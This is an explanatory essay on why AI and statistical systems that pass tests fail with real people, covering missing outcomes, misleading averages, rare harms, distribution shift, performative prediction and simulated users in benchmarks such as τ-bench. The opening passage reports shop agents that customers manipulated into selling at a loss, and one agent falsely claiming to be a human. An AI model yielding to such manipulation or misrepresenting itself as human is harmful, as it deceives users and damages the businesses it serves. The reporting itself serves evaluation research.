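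Unlike ordinary shoppers, the employees who used the shop talked the agent into selling goods at a substantial loss, particularly cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal. The agent also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire" the agent for such a business. The agent did find suppliers for unusual products that employees requested, so it was useful for reasonable requests, but it could not reliably refuse unreasonable ones.

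A Claude agent that ran a vending machine at The Wall Street Journal had the same weakness. Over three weeks, its customers persuaded it to cut prices to zero, give away stock and buy a live fish, until the business went broke. Wang and colleagues class this as drift, because the agent moved away from its goal through a series of small concessions.

Staff at an AI company and journalists are more likely than most shoppers to test an agent for fun. But a few such customers can ruin a shop. Suppose an agent makes $1 on each of 49 ordinary sales, and the fiftieth customer persuades it to give away an item that cost $60. The agent has handled 98% of its customers correctly but lost $11 overall.

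The Decoder reports that in the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave the agent better tools and added shops in New York and London. The business became profitable, but people could still manipulate the agent, and it still made legal errors. Because Anthropic changed the models and tools together, the profit does not show how much of the improvement came from a better understanding of customers. Firm limits on discounts, for example, could protect a shop even if the agent still accepted everything customers told it.

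## Why do systems pass their tests and then fail with real people?

Anthropic learned how easily people could talk its shop agent into discounts only when it let them try. Other systems have failed after doing well in formal tests. The chatbots in the Oxford trial could answer medical exam questions well but did not help people work out what was wrong with them. Amsterdam's Smart Check looked fairer and more accurate than caseworkers until the city used it on live applications.

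Five problems can make even a correctly run test mislead the team that relies on it. Better tests can remove some of them, but others appear only when people start using the system.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Developers usually test a system by comparing its decisions with how past cases turned out, but often they know the outcomes of only some of those cases. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted software to help it decide on very small loans. The company's records showed whether borrowers had repaid the loans its officers approved, but nobody could tell whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. The company could therefore check the software's decision when it rejected someone the officers had approved, but not when it approved someone they had rejected.

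This is the selective labels problem, in which records contain an outcome only for people who were treated in a particular way. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that courts have the same problem with defendants held in jail before trial, because those defendants have no chance to miss a hearing. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing.

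The missing outcomes can matter a great deal. Suppose the software would approve 650 of 1,000 past loan applicants. Loan officers approved 550 of those 650, and 40 of the 550 defaulted. The officers turned down the other 100, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. If all 100 would have repaid, the default rate among the software's choices is 40 out of 650, or 6%. If none would have, it is 140 out of 650, or 22%. Checking more old records would not narrow this range, because they would also lack outcomes for the applicants the officers turned down.

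Developers often test a system on data they set aside from training, but the test won't reveal a gap that both sets of data share. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One program learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. In the records, fewer of them did die, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked well. A program using this rule might have recommended sending patients with asthma home, but the records could not show what would happen to them without that care.

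Following the rule would have improved a system's score on an ordinary accuracy test. Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, using 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. Both groups came from the same records, so the asthma pattern should have made predictions more accurate in each.

The most accurate models in the original project were neural networks. On one dataset, a neural network had an 86% chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than one who survived, compared with 77% for a simpler formula. The project's researchers still chose the formula. The formula had also learned the asthma rule, but they could see and correct it, whereas they could not tell what else the neural network had learned. Inspection works only if someone recognises a bad rule. Caruana and colleagues found that their own model also treated chronic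 lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, and they suspected the same cause.

Differences between decision-makers can make up for some of the missing outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method that relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. It starts with the defendants released by lenient judges, because their outcomes are known. The software then picks the riskiest of them to detain, until it has detained as many people as a stricter judge would. Researchers can compare the results with the stricter judge's record, provided that the lenient and stricter judges received similar cases. The method cannot test the release of people whom even the lenient judges would detain.

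A randomised trial gives better evidence. Suppose a bank randomly divides 2,000 applicants into two equal groups. In one group, loan officers decide alone and approve 600 loans, of which 60 default. In the other, they see the software's advice and approve 620 loans, of which 50 default. Apart from chance, both groups contain the same number of people who would default if given a loan. The officers with advice lent to ten fewer of them, so they must have turned down ten more. Since they turned down 20 fewer applicants overall, they must also have turned down 30 fewer people who would have repaid. The bank can work this out without knowing what any particular rejected applicant would have done.

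Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this kind of reasoning to a trial in which judges received a risk score for some defendants. The score did not make the judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a language model made them less accurate. However, D'Amour explains that a trial gives only a range for the accuracy of software that decides alone, because the software may release people whom no judge in the trial released.

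### What an average hides

Even complete records can mislead if developers reduce them to a single number. Researchers often score predictions of pedestrians' paths by average displacement error, which is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over the whole prediction and then over all pedestrians. Suppose a model misses 99 walkers by 0.2 metres each and misses one, who steps into the road, by 4 metres:

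average error = (99 × 0.2 + 1 × 4) / 100 = 0.238 metres

A second model whose predictions were off by 0.25 metres for every person would score worse, but a car using it would be much less likely to hit the person who stepped out.

Real models show a similar pattern. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, used drone recordings of an intersection in Aachen, Germany, to train models to predict 2.4 seconds of a pedestrian's movement from the previous 1.6 seconds. They counted how often a prediction's average error exceeded one metre, a limit they chose. They then penalised large errors more heavily during training. In a second change, they added information about crossing areas and about how soon the pedestrian and a car would collide if neither changed course.

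| Change to the model | Average error | Fall in average error | Fall in number of errors over one metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier penalty for large errors | 0.210 to 0.190 metres | 9.5% | 34.8% |
| Information on cars and crossings | 0.190 to 0.184 metres | 3.2% | 33.5% |

A developer who looked only at the average might have decided the second change was not worth making, although it removed a third of the remaining large errors. The results come from one intersection, so the size of the improvement may differ elsewhere.

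Averages are especially misleading when the hardest cases are also the most dangerous. *SAIL* (2026), which tested a prediction model for self-driving cars, found that errors were generally larger when the risk of a collision was higher. Most encounters on the road are uneventful, so they dominate the average. Some tests also make scores look better by letting a model predict several paths and counting only the one closest to what happened, even though a car has to choose its own path before it knows which prediction was right.

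Distance also doesn't show direction, so a car that passes a pedestrian half a metre closer than an expert driver would has the same error as one that passes half a metre further away. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) compared paths planned by driving software with an expert's and checked whether the differences created new dangers. Larger errors tended to mean more danger among the paths planned by one program, but the relationship was weaker across programs. The average error is therefore a poor basis for deciding which of two programs is safer.

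Scores for other machines can leave people out altogether. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, argue that humanoid robots are usually measured by whether they complete their tasks, which overlooks how people think and interact with them. For example, a robot that delivered every parcel could get a perfect score even if it startled everyone it passed.

Developers can fix much of this without collecting more data. They already have the error for every case, so they can report how many errors were large, how large they were and in which situations they occurred. But they can do this only for situations the test includes.

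### Harms too rare to appear in a test

A test can miss a rare harm by chance. Suppose a system seriously harms one user in 10,000. If its developers try it on 1,000 people, they have about a 90% chance of seeing no harm. If they then release it to a million people, it will harm about 100.

Statisticians have a simple rule for how much a clean record proves. If the true probability of failure in each trial is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

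(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. The true rate could be far lower, but the test does not show that.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use this rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned to include 1,250 patients given methoxyflurane, a painkiller. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

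The same calculation gives a much weaker bound for subgroups. If only 50 of those patients were over 80, no failures among them would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. The rule also assumes that researchers would notice any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing any conclusion from its absence.

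Driverless cars need a very large amount of testing. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

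That figure assumes a perfect record. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years with the same fleet. Measuring the rate this precisely also gets harder as cars get safer, because halving it doubles the miles needed.

Harms that happen more often are easier to measure. The US rate of reported injuries was 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would show that a car does no worse. Waymo can therefore report a strong result on injuries, while its record is too short to compare deaths separately. Its 271 million driverless miles are close to the RAND minimum, but the cars drove them in service on public roads, not in a test before release. Waymo also kept changing the software. The August 2025 version introduced the school bus fault, so miles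 driven by earlier versions were weak evidence of how that version would behave.

A clean record can prove little. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times without a death before the fatal crash. Even if every trip had been an independent test of the same software, that record would have been compatible with a rate of one death per 17,000 trips.

Developers can find some rare failures much sooner by staging dangerous situations. If a car never illegally passes a stopped school bus in 3,000 staged encounters, they can be fairly confident that it would do so in fewer than one in 1,000 such encounters. But this works only for dangers they have thought of. The results also depend on how realistically the people in the test behave, and artificial participants introduce errors of their own.

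### Different people and different conditions

The 3/n rule holds only if the test resembles later use. When the people or situations in use differ from those in the test, the difference is called a distribution shift. Avineri and colleagues point out that many datasets of pedestrian movement come from campuses and other places with few cars. A model can predict accurately how students walk across a courtyard and still fail at a junction, where people adjust their speed to traffic.

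A shift can do harm even if the system's false positive and false negative rates stay the same. If the thing a system looks for is rarer in use than in the test, its precision falls, meaning that a smaller share of the cases it flags are correct. Smart Check was vulnerable to this problem because suspicious cases were far more common in its training data than among the applications caseworkers normally saw.

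Google Flu Trends did well on old data and then went wrong for years. It used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, already published official figures, but they usually arrived about two weeks late.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes how Google's developers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some terms will match by coincidence or because they follow the same seasons. The developers removed terms about high school basketball, which is played in winter but has nothing to do with flu. The finished model still partly detected winter rather than flu, and it missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season.

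Google revised the model that year, but the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In early 2013, they were more than double the CDC's figures. Lazer and colleagues found that Google's average error was 56% larger than that of a simple projection from the CDC's delayed figures. A model that combined Google's estimates with those figures had an average error 25% smaller than the projection's. The searches therefore contained useful information, but Google's model could not replace the official data.

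Lazer and colleagues think that changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of the errors than alarming news about flu. Such news might have made people search more, but it does not easily explain errors that lasted for two years. In 2011, Google began suggesting more search terms, and in 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. The model's errors rose and fell with searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold. This evidence is indirect, because Google never published the full list of search terms in the model. If the explanation is right, one part of Google was changing the search behaviour that another part's model treated as fixed.

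Developers can reduce a shift they know about by testing the system on the people who will use it, in the places where they will use it, but they can't do this for changes that haven't happened yet, such as a pandemic in a new season or a redesign of the search page.

### Predictions that change behaviour

Sometimes the prediction itself causes the change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. In their main example, a bank charges higher interest to people who seem likely to default, and the higher payments make them more likely to default.

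A simple calculation shows how this can defeat an accurate model. Suppose a bank has always charged its customers the lowest interest rate, and 10% of them default. It now introduces a model, and sets interest according to the default rate that the model predicts. Each percentage point in the prediction adds half a point to the actual rate:

actual default rate = 10 + 0.5 × predicted default rate

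The bank trains its model on the old records, so the model correctly learns a rate of 10%. But acting on that prediction raises the actual rate to 15%. The bank notices the error and retrains the model on the new data, which changes the interest rate and makes the prediction wrong again:

| Version of the model | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 15% |
| Second | 15% | 17.5% |
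| Third | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| Fourth | 18.75% | 19.4% |
| After many more | 20% | 20% |

Retraining settles where the prediction equals the outcome it causes, which is x = 20 when we solve x = 10 + 0.5x. Each round halves the remaining distance to 20, so a few rounds get close. The first model would have passed any test on the old records, but its prediction was five points off as soon as the bank used it.

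Repeated retraining does not always bring predictions closer to outcomes. If each point in the prediction added a full point to the outcome, the outcome would always be 10 points higher than the latest prediction, however often the developers retrained the model. If each point added more than one point, the gap would grow with every retraining. A default rate cannot exceed 100%, but quantities without a fixed limit, such as prices, could keep rising.

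Predictions can also swing back and forth forever. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise, so retraining produces the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A traffic forecast could do something similar, because drivers may fill a road that is predicted to be clear and avoid one that is predicted to be jammed.

The paper's main theorem gives a general condition under which retraining is certain to settle:

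ε < γ / β

Here, ε measures how strongly the data change when the model changes. Both γ and β describe the penalty for the model's errors. γ is the penalty's minimum curvature as the model changes, and β is the fastest its slope can change. In the bank example, ε is 0.5, which is less than the γ/β of 1, so retraining settles. When the condition does not hold, retraining may still settle, but there is no guarantee.

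A model can settle and still be a bad one. The bank's final prediction of 20% is accurate, but twice as many people default as when everyone paid the lowest interest rate. An accuracy test would not reveal this. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares this to an echo chamber, because the data the model produces never contradict it. The data also do not show how a different model would perform if the bank used it.

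### Predictions that prevent what they predict

Some predictions are supposed to change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then offer them help. If the help works, more of those students graduate, and the prediction looks wrong.

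The same could happen to the English programme that telephones people at risk of falling. Suppose its model flags 340 people, of whom 270 would fall if nobody called them, so its precision is 79%. Each fall that the calls prevent would later be counted as a false alarm. If they prevent 90, only 180 of the people flagged will fall, and the model's precision will appear to be 53%.

A model retrained on these records would underestimate the risk faced by people like those who received help, and the authority might stop calling them. This is the asthma problem again, except that the system's own success would have created the misleading pattern.

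Retraining can also make a model too quick to flag people. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites research showing that a model's false positive rate rises when people rely too heavily on its predictions and developers then retrain it on the resulting cases. To avoid this, developers need to record who received help because of a prediction and compare them with similar people who did not.

### People who learn the rules

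Strategic adaptation occurs when people change their behaviour to get a better result from a system. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a family that learns a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. The family buys more books, which raises the student's predicted success but may not help the student.

Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with credit data on 18,357 people. Their simulated applicants could change three of the ten facts about them, including their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as their age. The more weight the model gave to one of these three facts, the more the applicants changed it. The changes did not affect whether they would repay, so a pattern that had helped predict repayment in the original data became less useful because the bank was using it.

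People who adapt to a system sometimes improve the outcome it is meant to predict. If a bank rewards people for paying off their debts, some will pay them off and become safer borrowers. A developer needs to know whether a fact causes the outcome or only tends to accompany it, and a test on old records usually cannot distinguish the two. The customers who argued Anthropic's agent into discounts also adapted, learning by trial and error what worked, as both honest and dishonest users of any system will.

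### What developers can learn only from use

Before release, developers can correct a misleading average, test the system on the right groups of people and stage known dangers, but they can't use old records to fill in missing outcomes. To learn those outcomes, someone has to decide some real cases differently. A bank could approve a small, random share of the applicants it would normally turn down and see who repays, accepting some losses for better information. But a hospital could not withhold intensive care from patients with asthma to find out how many would die.

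Very rare harms become measurable only when many people use a system. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend developing better ways to test driverless cars and designing regulations that can change as evidence accumulates. They expect some uncertainty to remain even with better testing.

How people respond to a system is the hardest thing to test in advance, because they can't respond until it exists. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that if developers know how people will react, they can simulate the reaction and train the model to handle it. But the simulation is also a model of behaviour, and it can be wrong in the same ways as any other.

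A small trial with real people is better evidence, although it can miss responses that depend on scale or time. A navigation app's shortcut stays clear if 1% of drivers use the app but jams if half of them do. Applicants have little reason to study a credit model during a one-month trial at one bank branch, but they would have good reason if it decided every loan in the country.

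## Can simulated people replace real people in tests?

A trial with real people is slow and expensive, and developers may need a new one each time they change the system. They can run a simulated user, a program that imitates a person, through the same test thousands of times overnight. The results are useful only if the program behaves enough like the people it replaces.

### The Overcooked experiments

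An early warning came from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), in which Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and serve it. Each soup scores points for both cooks.

The researchers trained some agents by pairing them with copies of themselves or with similar agents. Programs had learned to beat experts at Go this way. They trained another agent with a simulated human, a program they had taught to imitate recordings of people playing together. Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each person paired with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the simulated human did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

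Agents trained only with other agents developed rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots, and stood waiting for soup from it while their human partner filled the other. A partner's unexpected moves in a shared kitchen hurt both players, unlike an opponent's mistakes in Go.

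Carroll and colleagues had first tested the agents on a second simulated human, made from recordings they had held back. That test correctly favoured the agent trained with human data but exaggerated its advantage. They suspect that real people learned the other agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated human could not do.

They also suggested that training one agent in many different kitchens might force it to learn more flexible habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchens and the partners, and reports better coordination than earlier methods. It still tests the agents with 73 real people.

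### How τ-bench simulates a customer

Language models made it possible to simulate people who talk. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) became a widely used test of customer service agents, with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent has to get the information it needs by talking to a customer played by a language model, whereas most earlier tests gave the agent everything in the first message.

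In one task, the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. Her instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent can see the shop's policy and has software tools for looking up and changing orders, but it cannot see these instructions.

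The two models exchange messages until the simulated customer ends the conversation. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the right outcome is to return the bottle. A program then makes two checks, each scored 0 or 1, and multiplies them:

score = (database matches the right outcome) × (agent gave the required information)

For this task, the database must show the bottle's return and no other change, and the agent's messages must contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The check is fast and needs no human judge, but it can pass an agent that broke the rules, for example by returning the bottle before Mei confirmed.

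Simulation also lets developers measure consistency, because a simulated customer can make the same request many times in slightly different words. A human tester could hardly do this convincingly. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, its success rate is 75%, but both attempts succeed in only 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so its estimated chance of succeeding twice in a row is 54%. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task all eight times was about 25%.

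### The same tasks with real people

τ-bench measures how well an agent serves a language model. To find out whether this predicts how well it serves people, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the simulated customer. GPT-4o was always the agent. It completed 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company comparing two published scores could mistake a gap of nearly nine points for a better agent when the only difference was the customer.

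The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers. They chose 18 tasks by running each one five times with simulated customers and taking three tasks from each of six difficulty bands, from no successes in five runs (0%) to five (100%). Each participant did four tasks. To compare the results, the researchers adapted a measure called expected calibration error:

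calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people in band i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations that fall in that band. If sᵢ matched hᵢ in every band, the error would be zero.

Among American participants, the two worst bands were 0% and 60%. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded in three runs out of five. If both bands have equal weight:

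½ × |30.8 − 0| + ½ × |39.0 − 60| = ½ × 30.8 + ½ × 21.0 = 25.9 percentage points

The error across all six bands was 15.1 points, but comparing only the averages would have made the simulation look much more accurate. The simulated rate averaged 50% across the bands because the researchers chose the tasks that way, and the rate with American participants was 45.2%. These averages were close because errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

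Some of the gap in the hardest band is probably a product of the method. An agent that truly succeeds 30% of the time will fail five times in a row about once in six tries, so a few tasks may have landed in the 0% band through bad luck. This cannot explain the differences between groups of people, who all drew their tasks from the same 18:

| Age | Standard American English: success rate | Calibration error | African American Vernacular English: success rate | Calibration error |
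|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| 35 to 54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The agent served speakers of African American Vernacular English worse than speakers of Standard American English, and the simulation also predicted its performance with them less accurately. The difference in success remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, so its figures are less certain. All the speakers of this dialect were Black and all the speakers of Standard American English were white, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

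Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and these differences could be due to chance.

Simulated customers also led to different kinds of failure. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of those with people, where the customer was usually at fault. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might therefore work on the agent's own mistakes and neglect what it should do when a customer is unclear. However, the participants were acting out someone else's request from written instructions, so they may have made mistakes that real customers would not make.

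### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people act as customers across all 165 τ-bench tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on six measures and averaged them to get what they call the User-Sim Index. Four of the measures concern behaviour: how users write, how they give information, how they ask for or offer clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. For each habit, such as being polite, the researchers compared its frequency in the simulator (M) with its frequency in people (H):

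similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of about 48. The fifth measure is 100 minus the calibration error, and the sixth shows how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1. For reference, the researchers also compared different groups of people with each other:

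| Measure | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Giving information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reacting to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rates | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Index (average) | 76.0 | 92.7 |

An index like this can hide differences that matter for a particular use. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the simulated user, the agent's success rates were close to those with real people, but the model wrote very differently from them. That would be a serious fault in a test of whether an agent understands short or abrupt messages.

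Zhou and colleagues say that simulated customers put the agent in "easy mode". A real customer may write that she needs help with a return and wait to be asked for details, while a simulated one tends to give a name, email address, order number and date at once. When GPT-4o simulated the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. When an agent got something wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers politely tried another approach. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers.

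Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour did not solve the problem. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, but the researchers think this was because the models followed the task instructions poorly. Telling an ordinary model about the known differences did not help overall either. In a small test of 50 tasks, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, because making some habits more human made others less so.

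The study also casts doubt on τ-bench's automatic check. Of the conversations that failed the check, people considered 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. A customer may be satisfied with an agent that correctly explains why the shop can't do what she wants, or annoyed by one that changes the database correctly. The state of the database is a proxy for good service, and making the simulated customer more realistic would not change that.

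These participants were also acting, so they had nothing to lose. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) avoids this weakness by using 2,790 real sales conversations that ended in either a verified purchase or no purchase. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept considering the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. A developer who trained a sales agent on such simulated customers would learn little about people who decide not to buy.

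### Simulated participants in behavioural research

Researchers also use language models in place of participants in psychology and economics experiments. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, repeated 12 published studies with ten models and tested 45 hypotheses that later research on people had supported. Where the original study found an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size.

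In one classic experiment, people tend to choose a sure outcome when the options are described as gains, but gamble when the same options are described as losses. The models often chose the sure outcome both times. In another experiment, students thought their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were, by 1.71 points on the study's scale. The typical gap among simulated students was 0.63 points.

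Adding facts such as age and occupation to the descriptions of the simulated participants slightly improved agreement with the human findings. Adding a life story as well made no difference on average, improving agreement for 15 hypotheses and reducing it for 11.

A simulation that reproduces familiar findings can still fail when researchers use it to compare two versions of something. A randomised experiment with people works because the version they receive cannot change who they were beforehand. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that this does not hold for simulated people. A language model told to play "a 30-year-old man" uses the whole conversation to fill in the rest. It may play a serious athlete if a health coach talks in technical terms, but someone who rarely exercises if the coach talks in general terms.

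A made-up example shows how this can create an effect from nothing. Suppose athletes rate any coach 6 out of 10 and inactive people rate any coach 8, so the coach's style makes no difference. If the technical coach's simulated clients become athletes 80% of the time, and the other coach's clients do so 20% of the time, the average ratings are:

technical coach: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4

general coach: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.6

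The general coach appears to be 1.2 points better, and simulating more clients would only make that wrong answer look more certain.

Lin, Yun and colleagues propose asking the simulated people about something that the treatment could not have changed, such as their race or political party. They then measure how far the answers differ between the two versions:

difference = ½ × Σ |P(answer | version 1) − P(answer | version 2)|

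If 70% of simulated people say they support a party after one conversation and 50% do after the other, the difference is 0.2. It should be close to zero, allowing for chance. The researchers ran this check on surveys and on agents that recommended books and films, and found substantial differences in most models they tested.

Fixing more facts about each person in advance often reduced the problem, but only if the facts were relevant to the experiment. Adding general facts such as region and income sometimes made it worse. This objection applies however human the simulated people sound, and a model that is better at working out who would be having a given conversation may be more prone to the problem.

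### A simulation built from a real job

Developers can make a simulation more realistic by basing it on a real event. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) put a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in charge of two workers in Cairo for five shifts. It sent them instructions by chat and had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to spend on building as many USB desk lamps as it could. The workers finished two. A shop had five suitable stands, but the model bought only one and never got enough others.

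Ahmed and Khalil used the chat records to build a simulation of the first two shifts, in which another copy of GPT-6.1 Sol plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city. They gave that copy a file of facts the workers had observed, such as prices and stock. They drew plausible values at random for things the workers had not seen.

At first, too little went wrong in the simulated city. An agent taped light strips inside cardboard tubes, a design it had never tested, and every lamp worked. The simulated workers' only mistakes were late reports and short detours. So the researchers counted how often things had gone wrong in Cairo and used a separate program to make workers misread instructions or take wrong turns at random.

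In the finished simulation, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per attempt. It had delivered none by the same point in Cairo, but that was only one attempt, so the difference means little. When the researchers added a page of advice on where to buy parts and who could wire them, its average rose to 9.2. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.2 lamps without the advice and 4.6 with it. Without the advice, both models often repeated the original mistakes with stands, partly because the simulation was designed to copy the real shortage.

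The most useful check was comparing the simulation with the real records. Six of the eight kinds of setback occurred at rates compatible with those in Cairo, but all 44 long car rides in the simulation ran late, compared with four of six real rides. The simulated technicians who wired the lamps always finished on time, whereas real technicians had missed three of five deadlines. Models that checked each attempt against the file of facts had missed this because the error was in the file. Ahmed and Khalil say they have no evidence that scores in the simulation predict how an agent would do with real workers.

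### Simulators grounded in real conversations

Critics of simulated users have mostly tested general-purpose models given a short description of whom to play. *RealUserSim* instead uses 7,275 profiles of how individual users behave, extracted from more than 14,000 real conversations with chatbots. These profiles raised the share of behaviour that matched real users from 24.2% to 45.3%. Agents' success on τ-bench tasks fell by about 3%, which is consistent with the simulated customers being harder to serve.

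Training a user simulator on real conversations can make it sound more natural, but it may then fail to carry out part of its task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports progress on both problems, though real conversations still sounded much more natural. Its small model generates 100 usable conversations for $0.11, compared with $205.20 for a leading general-purpose model. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search system wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Rewriting the simulator's instructions did not make its behaviour realistic, but retraining the model made it behave more like real users.

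An imperfect simulator can be good enough if developers use it only to decide what to test next. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with many customers in Brazil, does this for the agent that handles questions about payment cards. The simulated customers wrote too much. Only 22% of them wrote 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real customers. Yet when the researchers tested four versions of the agent that the bank had already used on simulated customers, they correctly identified the best and the worst, but ranked the middle two in the wrong order.

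The bank then tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and tested a promising one on real customers. The share of customers who resolved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction. The simulation also exposed technical faults before any customer encountered them.

Four versions are too few to establish that the simulator ranks agents reliably, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. Nubank didn't test the configurations that the simulation rejected, so nobody knows whether one of them was better. But the method limits the damage from a wrong prediction, because an agent that does well only in simulation still has to pass the live test.

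Simulators can also help train agents. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that training with more realistic simulated users produced better assistants when tested on requests from real conversations. The assistants mainly got better at dealing with the user, not at solving the underlying problem.

### Checking a simulator against people

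How much human evidence a simulator needs depends on the claim it supports. A developer looking for crashes needs very little, because a crash is a fault whether a real or simulated person causes it, but one choosing between two agents needs evidence that the simulator ranks them as tests with real people would. Suppose one agent asks customers for missing details and the other does not. Simulated customers who volunteer everything could make the second agent look better, even though it would do worse with real people.

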